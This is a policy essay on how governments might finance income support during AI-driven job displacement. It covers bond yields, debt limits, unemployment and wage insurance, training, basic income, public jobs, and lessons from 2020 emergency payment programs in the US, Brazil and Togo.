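Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low in 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published their argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. More recent evidence does not settle which is true. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term American yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about growth should raise yields. In April 2026, Barhoumi and colleagues found limited evidence that investors expected extremely fast growth soon.

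The average yield on the G7's ten-year bonds rose by more than one percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026) lists expected AI growth as one cause, along with an oil price shock, persistent inflation, government debt and strong demand for investment. AI also affects rates more directly, through AI companies' own bond sales. These add to the demand for capital, the IMF's Georgieva said in September, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

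The rise in yields is small compared with what would happen if investors expected transformative AI, which Chow and colleagues define as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. In the example above, one extra percentage point on the real rate corresponds to one extra point of expected growth. Even if AI explained the entire increase in yields, investors would be expecting only a modest increase in growth.

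Investors seem to expect a slow transition, which ordinary budgeting could handle. This is only mildly reassuring for a finance ministry, because if investors are wrong, interest rates could jump when they change their minds, perhaps just as governments begin borrowing to support displaced workers.

The theory may be wrong about the direction of interest rates during the transition years. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues that AI could lower rates over the medium term. People who fear for their jobs may save more and buy safe assets such as government bonds, especially if the gains from AI go to a small group of shareholders. Investors who expect growth to improve public finances may also accept lower yields. The argument about saving fits a jobs shock well, but the argument about investors depends on growth improving the budget, which Dynan and colleagues' breakdown makes doubtful.

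### Costs that come before the gains

Moody's, whose credit ratings influence what governments pay to borrow, warned in February 2026 against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall." Its analysts expect AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent a year on average across 106 countries. According to *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026), they also expect governments to face large bills before that happens, for infrastructure and for workers who need support or retraining. A fall in revenue from taxes on labor could match or exceed the other revenue gains from AI.

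Official AI budgets understate spending on infrastructure because much of the investment goes through state companies and funds. Government spending labeled as AI is often less than 1 percent of GDP. China's state grid operators plan a 5 trillion yuan expansion for AI and data centers, equal to 4 percent of GDP. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has announced a project worth 9 percent of GDP. South Korea spends 0.4 percent of GDP on AI directly, while its new state investment fund plans to invest 5.7 percent of GDP in high technology over five years.

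Unlike support payments, these projects leave the state with something it can use or sell. But if AI earns less than planned, the government may have to cover the losses. In the baseline path of the IMF's rehearsal, investors lost confidence in AI companies in 2027, so a government could face such losses while benefit claims are rising.

Moody's also lists gains, including better tax enforcement worth up to 1.3 percent of GDP in countries where enforcement is weak. Its argument about timing is still persuasive for the United States. Reason calculates that even by 2036, the revenue from an extra percentage point of productivity growth would cover only about a fifth of a projected $4.4 trillion deficit.

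### How much room governments have

Governments would enter a transition with little spare fiscal capacity. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect global public debt to exceed 100 percent of GDP by 2030, a level last seen just after the Second World War. They put the world's primary deficit at about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026, 0.7 points above the roughly 2.6 percent that would keep the debt ratio steady. The illustrative shock would add five or six times that amount to the gap.

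Interest takes a growing share of budgets as governments replace old low-rate bonds with new ones at higher rates. Interest payments rose from 2 to nearly 3 percent of world GDP in four years. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect U.S. interest payments to reach 5.7 percent of GDP in 2031, about as much as Social Security and roughly double the pre-pandemic share of about 2.8 percent. The IMF estimates that the global fiscal buffer has fallen from more than 1 percent of GDP a decade ago to near zero, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade body.

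The next table gives the IMF's April 2026 projections. They cover all levels of government, so the American figure is higher than federal debt alone.

| | Debt in 2026, % of GDP | Deficit in 2026, % of GDP | Projected debt in 2031, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 204 | 2.0 | 193 |
| United States | 126 | 7.5 | 142 |
| France | 118 | 4.9 | 121 |
| China | 107 | 8.2 | 127 |
| United Kingdom | 104 | 3.9 | 103 |
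| Germany | 65 | 3.8 | 74 |
| Low-income countries | 47 | 3.5 | 44 |

Germany could add the full 22 points to its debt ratio by 2031 and still have a lower ratio than the United States does today. But a low ratio does not always mean a country has room to borrow, since interest already takes more than 15 percent of tax revenue in low-income countries.

Nobody knows how much debt is too much. Rodrigo Valdés, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, said in October that "tipping points are unknown" (Morningstar, *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To*, 2026). The IMF does estimate how high debt could go if things turn out badly. In April it put this "debt-at-risk" near 117 percent of world GDP three years ahead, about 20 percentage points above its central projection (IMF, 2026). If the illustrative shock happened worldwide, it would add enough debt to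 close that gap, even without a war, recession or banking crisis.

### The case for borrowing through the transition

The IMF wants governments to reduce deficits now. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) quotes Georgieva comparing the world economy to a boat whose ability to maneuver is "impaired by a heavy load of public debt." But this advice is for a time without mass job losses. In its *Fiscal Monitor* (2026), the IMF accepts that crises "rightly demand emergency support," and it wants governments to rebuild reserves so that they can provide it.

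Cutting support in the middle of a shock could also raise the debt ratio rather than lower it, because consumers would spend less and GDP would shrink. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers rising debt unquestionably necessary when the economy does badly, provided that the ratio stabilizes and then falls in good times. It warns against counting on AI to achieve that.

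Fairness is another argument for borrowing. If AI makes people in 2050 far richer, it seems reasonable for them to pay part of the cost of protecting those who lose their jobs in 2030. Dynan and colleagues consider a version in which an ideal planner would let today's population consume some of the future gains. They find that this does not determine how large deficits should be. High returns on investment might justify saving more now, and households that expect to be richer may already be spending more.

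Growth could also make the debt manageable without repayment. To bring the ratio back to its starting level after five years, GDP would have to be 17.5 to 22 percent above its previous path, if interest rates did not change. The 8 percent gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario would undo about half of the increase, before counting extra tax revenue. Growth in their extreme scenario is more than enough, but far more workers are displaced, so support would cost much more.

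Borrowing on this scale would push interest rates up somewhat. The CBO assumes that each percentage point increase in the debt-to-GDP ratio raises rates by about 0.02 percentage points. Twenty extra points of debt would therefore raise rates by 0.4 points and eventually cost about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Dabla-Norris and Valdes report that long-term American rates have become more sensitive to projected debt, so the effect could now be larger. Still, this is a modest cost for preventing several million households from losing their income all at once.

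The case for borrowing is much weaker if the losses are permanent. If the extra deficit of 3.5 percent of GDP never ended, debt would stop rising only at about 370 percent of GDP under the debt equation, far above even Japan's level. That result rests on the favorable assumption that economic growth stays one percentage point above the interest rate. If growth only matched the interest rate, debt would keep rising indefinitely. Borrowing can pay for support while workers find new jobs or a government sets up new taxes, but it cannot replace those taxes.

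Governments could prepare by selling more long-term bonds before a shock, which would fix their interest costs for longer, though usually at a slightly higher rate. Several advanced economies are instead refinancing more of their debt at shorter maturities, so a jump in interest rates would reach their budgets sooner. Elmendorf told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI could affect federal taxes and spending.

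## What income support would cost

Support for displaced workers accounts for most of the extra borrowing in the illustrative shock. The estimate of 2.9 percent of GDP a year assumes that every displaced worker receives half their old pay all year. Existing American programs would pay much less, and to far fewer people.

### The cost formula

The lost pay is a share of all wages, and wages are a share of GDP, so:

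yearly cost as a share of GDP = displaced share of the wage bill × replacement rate × labor share

The replacement rate is the benefit as a percentage of the worker's old wage. For the illustrative shock, the cost would be 10 percent × 50 percent × 57 percent, or 2.85 percent of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $855 billion a year, divided among about 16 million recipients if they had earned average pay.

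Multiplying the result by the share of displaced workers who receive the benefit, and by the fraction of the year for which they receive it, brings the formula closer to real programs.

| Who receives what | First-year cost, % of GDP | In a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone displaced, half of old pay, all year | 2.9 | $855 billion |
| Everyone, three quarters of old pay, all year | 4.3 | $1,280 billion |
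| Everyone, half of old pay, 26 weeks | 1.4 | $430 billion |
| Everyone, half of old pay, 12 weeks | 0.7 | $200 billion |
| Half of those displaced, half of old pay, all year | 1.4 | $430 billion |
| A quarter of those displaced, 35% of old pay, 26 weeks | 0.25 | $75 billion |

The last row is roughly what American unemployment insurance provides in ordinary times. It costs less than a tenth as much as the first row, mainly because most displaced workers would get nothing.

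Income support would cost less as people found new jobs, and everyone still out of work would keep receiving it. Five years of half pay would cost a total of 14 percent of one year's GDP if nobody found work, but 5.5 percent if half of the people still out of work found comparable jobs at the end of each year.

Income support costs less at its peak if the shock is gradual. Suppose the same wages disappear in equal steps over five years, and each person can draw support for two years. The people on benefits at any time then account for at most 4 percent of the original wage bill, and supporting them costs at most 1.1 percent of GDP a year. But if nobody finds new work, three fifths of the displaced workers will have used up their support by the end of the fifth year.

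The 2.9 percent may be somewhat high for a benefit based on cash pay, because the labor share also includes what employers spend on health insurance and pensions. Cash pay is about three quarters of the total, so replacing half of it would cost about 2.1 percent of GDP. In the United States, though, many people who lose a job also lose their health insurance, so the government might have to spend the difference on health coverage.

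### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wage while they look for a new job. States collect a payroll tax from employers, keep the money in trust funds and set their own benefits within federal rules. Employers with a record of layoffs pay a higher rate, so a firm that replaces staff with software bears some of the cost. The charge is small because federal rules require states to tax at least the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, and some large states, including California and Florida, tax no more than that.

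Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Massachusetts pays for up to 30 and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina for at most 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Florida pays at most $275 a week, so an analyst there who loses a job paying $100,000 a year can collect $3,300 over 12 weeks, less than two weeks of the old salary.

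Many people likely to lose work to AI would not qualify for unemployment insurance. Applicants generally need about a year of sufficient earnings, which excludes new graduates and many part-time workers. Freelancers and gig workers usually have no employer paying unemployment tax for them. These gaps affect young people trying to get hired, the group in which the first signs of displacement have appeared.

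Eligible people often don't claim unemployment benefits. According to Equitable Growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, and claims have not kept pace with rising unemployment in 2026. Confusing rules and complicated applications are among the reasons. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) suggests having labor unions run jobless benefits and retraining, as unions help to do in Denmark and Sweden. That could bring more people into the system, but American union membership is at a historic low, so unions would first have to build much of the organization needed.

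The trust funds are far too small for the illustrative shock. States held roughly $75 billion in them before the pandemic, enough to cover the last row of the table but only about a sixth of the cost of 26 weeks of half pay for everyone. States can borrow from the federal government when a fund runs out, but in 2025 California alone still owed about $20 billion from the last time its fund ran out. After the Great Recession, many states cut benefits because their funds had run down. They could do the same in a long transition, just as more people came to depend on the money.

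Congress usually expands unemployment benefits temporarily during a downturn. Equitable Growth counts nine such expansions, which were needed partly because the automatic program for extra weeks of benefits has worked badly. Even with extensions in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many recipients ran out of benefits before they found work, and their income and spending then dropped sharply.

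Critics worry that larger benefits discourage work. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Evidence on American unemployment insurance suggests a smaller effect. Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found little reduction in work, and reports that North Carolina's cuts in 2013 led people into jobs that paid less and suited them less well. The concern also weakens when jobs are scarce. If 16 million people are competing for 7 million openings, a claimant who searches harder mostly takes a job that another claimant would have had.

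*AI and Role of Fiscal Policies* (Dabla-Norris, 2025) presents the results of 2024 modeling by IMF staff that combined unemployment insurance with training. In the model, automation reduces labor in one of two sectors by 20 percent, and unemployment rises during the transition because workers' skills don't match the remaining jobs. Temporarily raising unemployment benefits supports people without work, and adding training subsidies reduces the surge in unemployment.

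The model is more useful for choosing a mix of policies than for budgeting a rapid transition. It assumes that taxes on labor income fund the whole package in every period, so the tax has to rise while employment is falling. It also assumes that workers can move into a second sector, but they would have fewer alternatives if AI spread across most office work at once.

### Wage insurance

Unemployment insurance usually stops when somebody takes a job, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance starts at that point and covers part of the difference between the old and new wage for a limited time. If it covers half, a worker who goes from $60,000 to $42,000 receives $9,000 a year. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) presented it as a way to help workers through a shift driven by AI or changes in energy.

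If everyone displaced in the illustrative shock found work at 70 percent of their old pay, covering half of their lost pay would cost about 0.9 percent of GDP a year (10 percent × 30 percent × 50 percent × 57 percent). That is less than a third of the cost of paying the same people half their old wage if they remained unemployed.

The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports. Its wage insurance paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, uses the age limit as a natural experiment, comparing workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young.

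Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Most of the gain came from spending less time without a job. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself, because people who worked more paid more tax and drew less in other benefits.

An older Canadian experiment was less encouraging. In the 1990s, it offered displaced workers 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years if they found full-time work within about six months. The offer had only a small effect on how quickly they found work.

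Neither program operated when employers in many industries were cutting staff at the same time. Wage insurance makes people more willing to accept available jobs, so it helps much less when there are few. The American rules would also exclude many professionals, since a lawyer whose pay drops from $200,000 to $90,000 still earns too much to qualify.

Losses are harder to insure when workers keep their jobs but their pay falls. Covering half of the losses would cost the same 2.9 percent of GDP if the shock cut pay instead of jobs. But if the government made up part of every pay cut, employers would have a reason to cut pay further. Limiting wage insurance to people who have lost a job avoids this problem but excludes workers whose pay falls in the jobs they keep.

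### Training

Training costs much less than replacing wages. At $10,000 per person, courses for 16 million people would cost about $160 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP, although trainees would also need money to live on.

General retraining has a mixed record. A large randomized evaluation of the main federal job programs in the 2010s found that offering money for training, on top of help with finding work, did not clearly raise earnings over the first two and a half years. A 2018 study by Hyman found better results for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits. He compared similar workers who got different decisions by chance, because some government investigators approved more cases than others. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

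Programs that train people for particular industries with unfilled jobs have done better. They screen applicants, teach skills that employers in the industry recognize, and help graduates into work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials and found lasting earnings gains, from just over 10 percent in some programs to more than 30 percent in others. Graduates earned more mostly because they entered better-paid occupations, rather than because they were more likely to work.

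Multiplying those gains by 16 million would be a mistake, because the programs were small and selective and mainly helped low-wage workers move into better-paid jobs. Many people displaced by AI would be going from good salaries to lower ones. The programs also depended on knowing which occupations would keep hiring, and AI can now do much of the work in computer support, one of the successful fields. A government expanding this approach would need to check regularly whether graduates were still finding jobs, and close courses quickly when they weren't.

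### Insurance for job losses caused by AI

Some proposals would create a separate benefit for the AI transition. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings, October 2026) is a costed scheme to protect workers from AI-driven disruption. Litan and the economist Lori Kletzer had proposed wage insurance for displaced workers in 2001. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* uses the similar term "AI transition insurance" for unemployment insurance covering job losses directly related to automation.

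The cost of such a scheme depends heavily on who qualifies. A scheme that paid half wages for a year to a tenth of the workers displaced in the illustrative shock would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP, and covering all of them would cost about 3 percent.

Deciding who qualifies for support as a worker displaced by AI would be difficult. Suppose an insurance company cuts 100 claims handlers: 20 because software replaces them, 30 because a rival that uses AI has taken some of its customers, and 50 because high interest rates have hurt sales. A rule that covered only workers replaced by software would help 20 of them. A rule that also covered jobs lost to rivals using AI would help 50, but an official would have to establish why the customers left. In practice the three causes would overlap, and nobody would know which cause applied to each handler.

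The people supplying the evidence would also have a stake in the answer. Workers would want their job losses attributed to AI if that brought a better benefit. Employers might avoid that explanation if it raised their taxes, or welcome it if blaming technology sounded better to investors than admitting to weak sales. National data are little help, since Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive. A caseworker is unlikely to be able to determine whether AI caused one clerk's job loss if economists cannot determine its effect on whole occupations.

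To get Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to their job losses. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Imports were easier to trace than AI would be, because customs officials count them at the border.

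The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and favors repairing unemployment insurance for everyone. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason." Third Way's *An AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national minimum for unemployment benefits with automatic triggers, along with federal wage insurance.

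Dropping the test of cause raises the cost, because everyone who is out of work then gets the better benefit. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in mid-2026. Paying all unemployed people half their former wages would cost at most 1.3 percent of GDP a year, and probably much less, since they tend to have earned below-average wages and some already receive benefits. That is a large sum, but the benefit would also protect people in ordinary recessions, and claimants would not have to wait for an investigation into why they lost their jobs.

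In November 2026, Equitable Growth called for helping workers despite the uncertainty. Its argument is persuasive for repairs that would be worthwhile even without AI, such as covering more workers and simplifying claims, but less so for expensive measures that make sense only if mass displacement occurs.

### When the jobs do not come back

Insurance works when most people are paying in and few are claiming. Suppose everyone earns the same, every unemployed person receives half pay, and a tax on the remaining wages covers the cost:

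required tax rate = replacement rate × unemployed share ÷ employed share

The tax is about 2 percent of wages when 4 percent of workers are unemployed, 8 percent when 14 percent are, and 21 percent when 30 percent are. At that last level, unemployment is too common to insure against through a tax on wages alone, and the scheme needs other funding. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* makes the same point about Social Security and Medicare, which would lose contributors as automation advanced. It adds that workers from an obsolete industry cannot simply wait for hiring to recover.

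Time limits and search requirements also stop making sense. They are meant to get people back into open jobs, but a person who has applied for 200 jobs in a disappearing occupation gains little from applying for 20 more. Many would give up and lose their benefits. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent displacement, the unemployment rate rises by 2 points while the share of people in the labor force falls by 4. Most of the people without work in that scenario are therefore no longer looking for it, and current unemployment insurance would pay them nothing.

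Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues that if joblessness is short-lived, the government should insure lost income and help people move to other industries. If joblessness is large and persistent, Marinescu argues, an income guarantee should replace insurance, with less emphasis on getting people into work. Anthropic proposed a similar sequence in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its framework has tiers for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, and lists basic income among the options for the last tier.

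Temporary and permanent job losses look alike at first. The American unemployment rate reached 10 percent in the 2009 recession and then recovered. A better sign of permanent loss would be the share of recipients who use up their unemployment benefits without finding work. In normal times, about a third of American recipients do. If two thirds did so for a couple of years while output was growing, a government would have good grounds for moving from insurance to an income guarantee. Until then it could keep extending insurance, which is less costly than starting a permanent program by mistake.

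### Universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, regardless of work or need. It would reach the groups that insurance misses: new graduates, freelancers, people who have stopped looking for work and people whose pay has fallen. Recipients would not have to prove that AI had hurt their pay or job prospects.

Paying $1,000 a month to each of 265 million American adults would cost a gross $3.2 trillion a year, or 10.6 percent of GDP. This is nearly four times the cost of half pay for everyone displaced in the illustrative shock, yet many displaced workers would get much less than they would from half pay. The analyst who lost a $100,000 job would receive $12,000 a year instead of $50,000.

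The net burden would be smaller than the gross figure, because many people would fund their own payment through taxes. For example, a flat tax of 10.6 percent on all income would just cover the cost. Somebody with an income of $50,000 would pay $5,300 in tax and receive $12,000, a net gain of $6,700. Somebody with $400,000 would pay $42,400 and receive the same $12,000, a net loss of $30,400. People with about $113,000 would break even.

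The net cost is the money that moves from people who lose to people who gain. The Tax Policy Center estimates that the top fifth receive 55 percent of income, so they would pay 55 percent of the tax and get back about 20 percent of the payments. The difference is 35 percent of $3.2 trillion, or $1.1 trillion a year, which is 3.7 percent of GDP. Counting transfers within the other four fifths would raise this slightly.

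A UBI could cost people who pay in more than they receive not much more than a good insurance benefit would, but the government would still have to collect the gross amount. Cancelling other benefits would reduce that amount but hurt people who now rely on them. A retiree who exchanged a $24,000 Social Security pension for a $12,000 UBI would be much worse off.

The largest American trial suggests that people work slightly less when they receive such a payment. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenResearch, a nonprofit, gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. Those with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. In a tight job market, the economy loses that work. The loss matters less if jobs are scarce, since somebody else may want the hours. The trial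 could not test how prices or wages would respond if everybody got the money.

Growiec and colleagues see a stronger case for basic income once AI can do all essential work. In their framework, physical capital, such as computers and robots, is then the scarce factor, and the share of income going to its owners rises toward 100 percent. They favor either a UBI that rises with capital income and is funded by capital taxes, or universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the assets. If the payment instead stayed at $12,000 while the economy doubled, its cost would fall from 10.6 to 5.3 percent of GDP, and recipients would be poorer relative to everyone else.

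### Public jobs

Money replaces only part of what people lose with a job. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that full employment should be the goal if AI causes major job losses. Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, criticizes Silicon Valley for promoting basic income as a way to "accept and cope with – not counteract" permanently higher joblessness.

Some experimental evidence supports the view that work has value beyond pay. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received the same amount in cash without working, and a control group received neither. Work improved mental well-being considerably more than cash did, and 66 percent of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees in camps have few other ways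 to spend their days, so the effect may be smaller for an American accountant with savings and a social life.

*Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026) reports a poll in which 58 percent of voters gave priority to funding new jobs and basic needs for displaced workers. The option combined jobs with support, so the poll did not measure whether voters wanted jobs or support more.

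The government can provide work most directly by hiring people. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called in The American Prospect (2026) for a mass employment program paid for by AI companies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Casar's bill would tax those companies to fund jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* combines government jobs with taxes on excess profits and mandatory severance pay. The severance pay would make employers cover the first weeks or months of unemployment.

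Full-time jobs at $20 an hour for 16 million people would cost about $670 billion a year in wages. Supervisors, equipment and materials might add a quarter, bringing the total to roughly $840 billion, or 2.8 percent of GDP. Giving the same people half their old pay without requiring them to work would cost about as much, and the public would not get the benefit of their work. But a person who had earned $100,000 would make less than $42,000 in one of these jobs.

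Hiring 16 million people, about 10 percent of the labor force, would be very hard, as would finding useful tasks and competent managers for all of them. The Works Progress Administration, the largest American job program of the 1930s, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak, or 6 percent of the labor force. Smaller programs have had good results. In Marienthal, Austria, south of Vienna, a job guarantee for people unemployed for more than a year improved participants' incomes and well-being and nearly eliminated long-term unemployment there. It started with fewer than a hundred people, so local officials could design jobs to suit them.

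AI also limits which jobs are worth creating. A program that put displaced clerks back into offices would pay people to do what software does more cheaply. Elder care, housing repair and classroom help are better candidates for now, because they need physical work or personal contact. Most displaced office workers would need training for these jobs, and some would be unwilling or unable to do them, so the government would have to offer cash support alongside a public job program.

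## Whether payments can reach people in time

The cost estimates for income support assume that the money arrives when people need it, and many households cannot wait long. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37 percent of respondents said they could not cover a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, published in September 2026.

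### From a decision to money in an account

A benefit agency needs six things in place to pay people quickly and correctly.

| Step | What the agency needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Register | A list of people who might qualify, with contact details | People missing from the list have to apply from scratch |
| Proof of identity | A card, number or database that links each applicant to one real person | Thieves apply in other people's names, or outdated records block honest applicants |
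| Eligibility check | Current facts about jobs, income and family | The agency pays the wrong people, or delays claims while it looks for evidence |
| Payment channel | A bank account, mobile wallet or cash office | People without an account or phone cannot collect |
| Appeals | Staff who can correct mistakes | People with a valid claim go without money for months |
| Fraud control | Cross-checks against payroll, death and prison records | Losses grow before anyone notices |

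Checking eligibility is usually the weak point. An agency has to know what a person earns now, and there may be no record for people outside regular payrolls. The agency can then investigate each claim, which takes weeks, or accept the applicant's word, which makes fraud easier.

### Three emergency programs in 2020

The pandemic is the nearest thing to a full-scale test, because governments had to pay millions of people who had suddenly lost their income.

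| | United States | Brazil | Togo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Expanded unemployment insurance | Auxílio Emergencial | Novissi |
| Time to first payment | 25 to 50 days after the law on average, depending on the benefit | 6 days after the law | Launch 8 days after the declaration of an emergency |
| People reached | One in six adults | 68.3 million, about a third of the population | Up to 920,000, about a quarter of adults |
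| Errors | Fraud took an estimated 11 to 15% of benefits | An estimated 18% of spending broke the program's rules | No overall estimate |
| Already in place | Employers' wage records; separate claims systems in each state | Welfare register, tax numbers, a large state-owned bank | Voter register, mobile money |

The error rates are not directly comparable, because the American figure covers only fraud and the Brazilian one includes honest mistakes.

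In the United States, a law enacted on March 27, 2020 added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them for people who had used theirs up. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for the self-employed and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. New claims rose to ten times their usual level within two to three weeks. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) found that the first PUA payment took 38 days on average. Across the new programs, the time ranged from 3 days in the fastest state to 111 in the slowest. Every state had the same federal law and money, so differences in administration probably explain most of that range. The audit attributed delays to old computer systems, too few staff and late federal guidance.

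The delays continued after the programs started. *COVID-19* (2022), a second audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, estimated that at least 6.2 million of 29 million people eligible for regular benefits waited a month or more for their first payment. States paid 67 percent of claimants on time in the spring of 2020 but only 51 percent that summer, compared with a federal standard of 87 percent.

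PUA at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. In four states that the auditors examined closely, 22 of 98 sampled PUA claims were probably fraudulent, compared with 3 of 116 regular claims, which states could check against employers' wage records. The auditors had picked high-risk states, but the contrast still suggests how much wage records help. More than half of the states that answered a survey had suspended some checks to pay people faster. *Unemployment Insurance*, a report from GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimates that fraud cost $100 billion to $135 billion nationwide. By May 2023, states had recovered about $1.2 billion of it.

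The same law also gave most American adults a one-time payment of up to $1,200, and more than 80 million people received it within about three weeks. The tax agency already had many people's bank details, and it only had to look up their income on an old tax return, without establishing whether they had lost a job.

Brazil paid informal workers, the self-employed and the unemployed 600 reais (about $107) a month. Officials told a World Bank webinar that the first payments went out six days after the law passed. As Derechos Digitales (2022) explains, people on the national welfare register received the aid automatically if they met the conditions, and everyone else applied through a website, a phone app or the post office. The register held only 37 percent of the people concerned, according to ITS Rio's *Brazil's “Auxílio Emergencial” & “Caixa Tem” apps* (2020). A state technology company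 checked applicants against 17 databases, and a state-owned bank automatically opened a free digital account for each recipient.

The databases reliably showed who had a formal job but had little on informal earnings or on who lived with whom. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, estimated that 54 billion reais went to people who did not qualify or who received too much. TCU's *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (2022) lists more than 700,000 civil servants and soldiers among the recipients auditors caught, who were paid partly because the defense ministry and local governments supplied their records late. The 54 billion figure may be too high, since it relies on a 2019 survey to calculate how many people should have qualified, and many more people then lost their income in the pandemic. TCU's *Quarto Relatório de Acompanhamento Especial* (2020) also estimates that about 2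 million eligible people on the welfare register received nothing.

Togo had no comprehensive social register, and few people had its national identity card. *G2Px in Togo* (Webster, Boko and Akogbeto) describes how the government's Novissi program instead used the voter register, which covered 93 percent of the population and was only a few months old. Applicants dialed a short code on a mobile phone and entered their voter card number, name, mother's name and birthday. The system looked up their occupation and address, and sent money to a mobile wallet if the occupation was usually informal and the address was in an area the program covered. The responsible minister told Behsudi (2022, *Technology-Driven Development*) that Novissi paid about 450,000 people within a week of its launch.

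Togo paid people quickly partly because it used occupation and address as substitutes for income, and partly because its payments were small and nearly uniform. The program paid $34 million, or about $37 per recipient, so each mistake cost little. American states had to calculate a separate benefit from each worker's past wages. A government that wanted to replace half of people's pay could immediately send every applicant a flat amount, then correct it when the wage records arrived.

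### How an AI shock would differ

A shock from AI would probably put less strain on the system for new claims and more on everything that follows. In the illustrative shock, about 16 million Americans lose their jobs. If these losses were spread over two years, states would receive about 150,000 new claims a week on top of the roughly 210,000 a week they handled in 2019. That is an increase of about 70 percent, compared with a tenfold jump in 2020. States would also have time to hire staff.

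However, claimants have to confirm regularly that they are still out of work. States handled about 1.7 million of these continued claims a week in 2019. If all 16 million displaced workers qualified and none found a job, weekly continued claims would reach nearly 18 million. They averaged about 22 million in the first year of the pandemic, but Congress ended the pandemic programs in September 2021. An AI shock might never ease enough for agencies to clear their backlogs.

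A longer program also needs repeated eligibility checks. Brazil at first checked people only when they applied, so some kept receiving aid after they found work. It began monthly checks in October 2020, and the first one removed 591,000 people who had gained a formal income.

The people affected would be different too. Office workers usually have a bank account and years of payroll records, so a government can identify and pay them more easily than street traders. But programs designed for poor informal workers would exclude many office workers. The version of Brazil's aid that began in September 2020 excluded anyone with taxable income above about 28,560 reais in 2019. A well-paid analyst who lost her job in 2020 would have been ineligible because of her 2019 salary.

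Governments also moved quickly in 2020 because everyone could see that an emergency had begun. Brazil's Congress lifted spending limits, and West Africa's central bank let people open mobile accounts remotely. Job losses from AI may not have such a clear start, so agencies would need either permanent legal powers to suspend normal rules or powers that a trigger activates.

### Who is missing from the registers

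Benefit registers mostly contain people who already pay a payroll tax or receive a benefit. Equitable Growth reports the size of several groups that American unemployment insurance tends to miss. In 2025, 16.5 million workers were self-employed, and 4.8 million people worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours, though only some of these part-timers fail to qualify. The insurance also tends to miss new graduates and school leavers. About 1.2 million people finished a bachelor's degree in 2024, and roughly as many left high school for the labor market instead of college.

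These exclusions are partly a choice. When Congress opened unemployment benefits to the self-employed in 2020, the share of unemployed people receiving them rose to as much as 88 percent. The share was 90 percent in California but only 25 percent in Florida, so expanding federal eligibility was not enough where state rules and systems stayed restrictive. Equitable Growth points to a modest weekly jobseeker's allowance as a permanent alternative for people whom unemployment insurance does not cover. The allowance would also put these people on a register before a crisis, which may be as valuable as the money.

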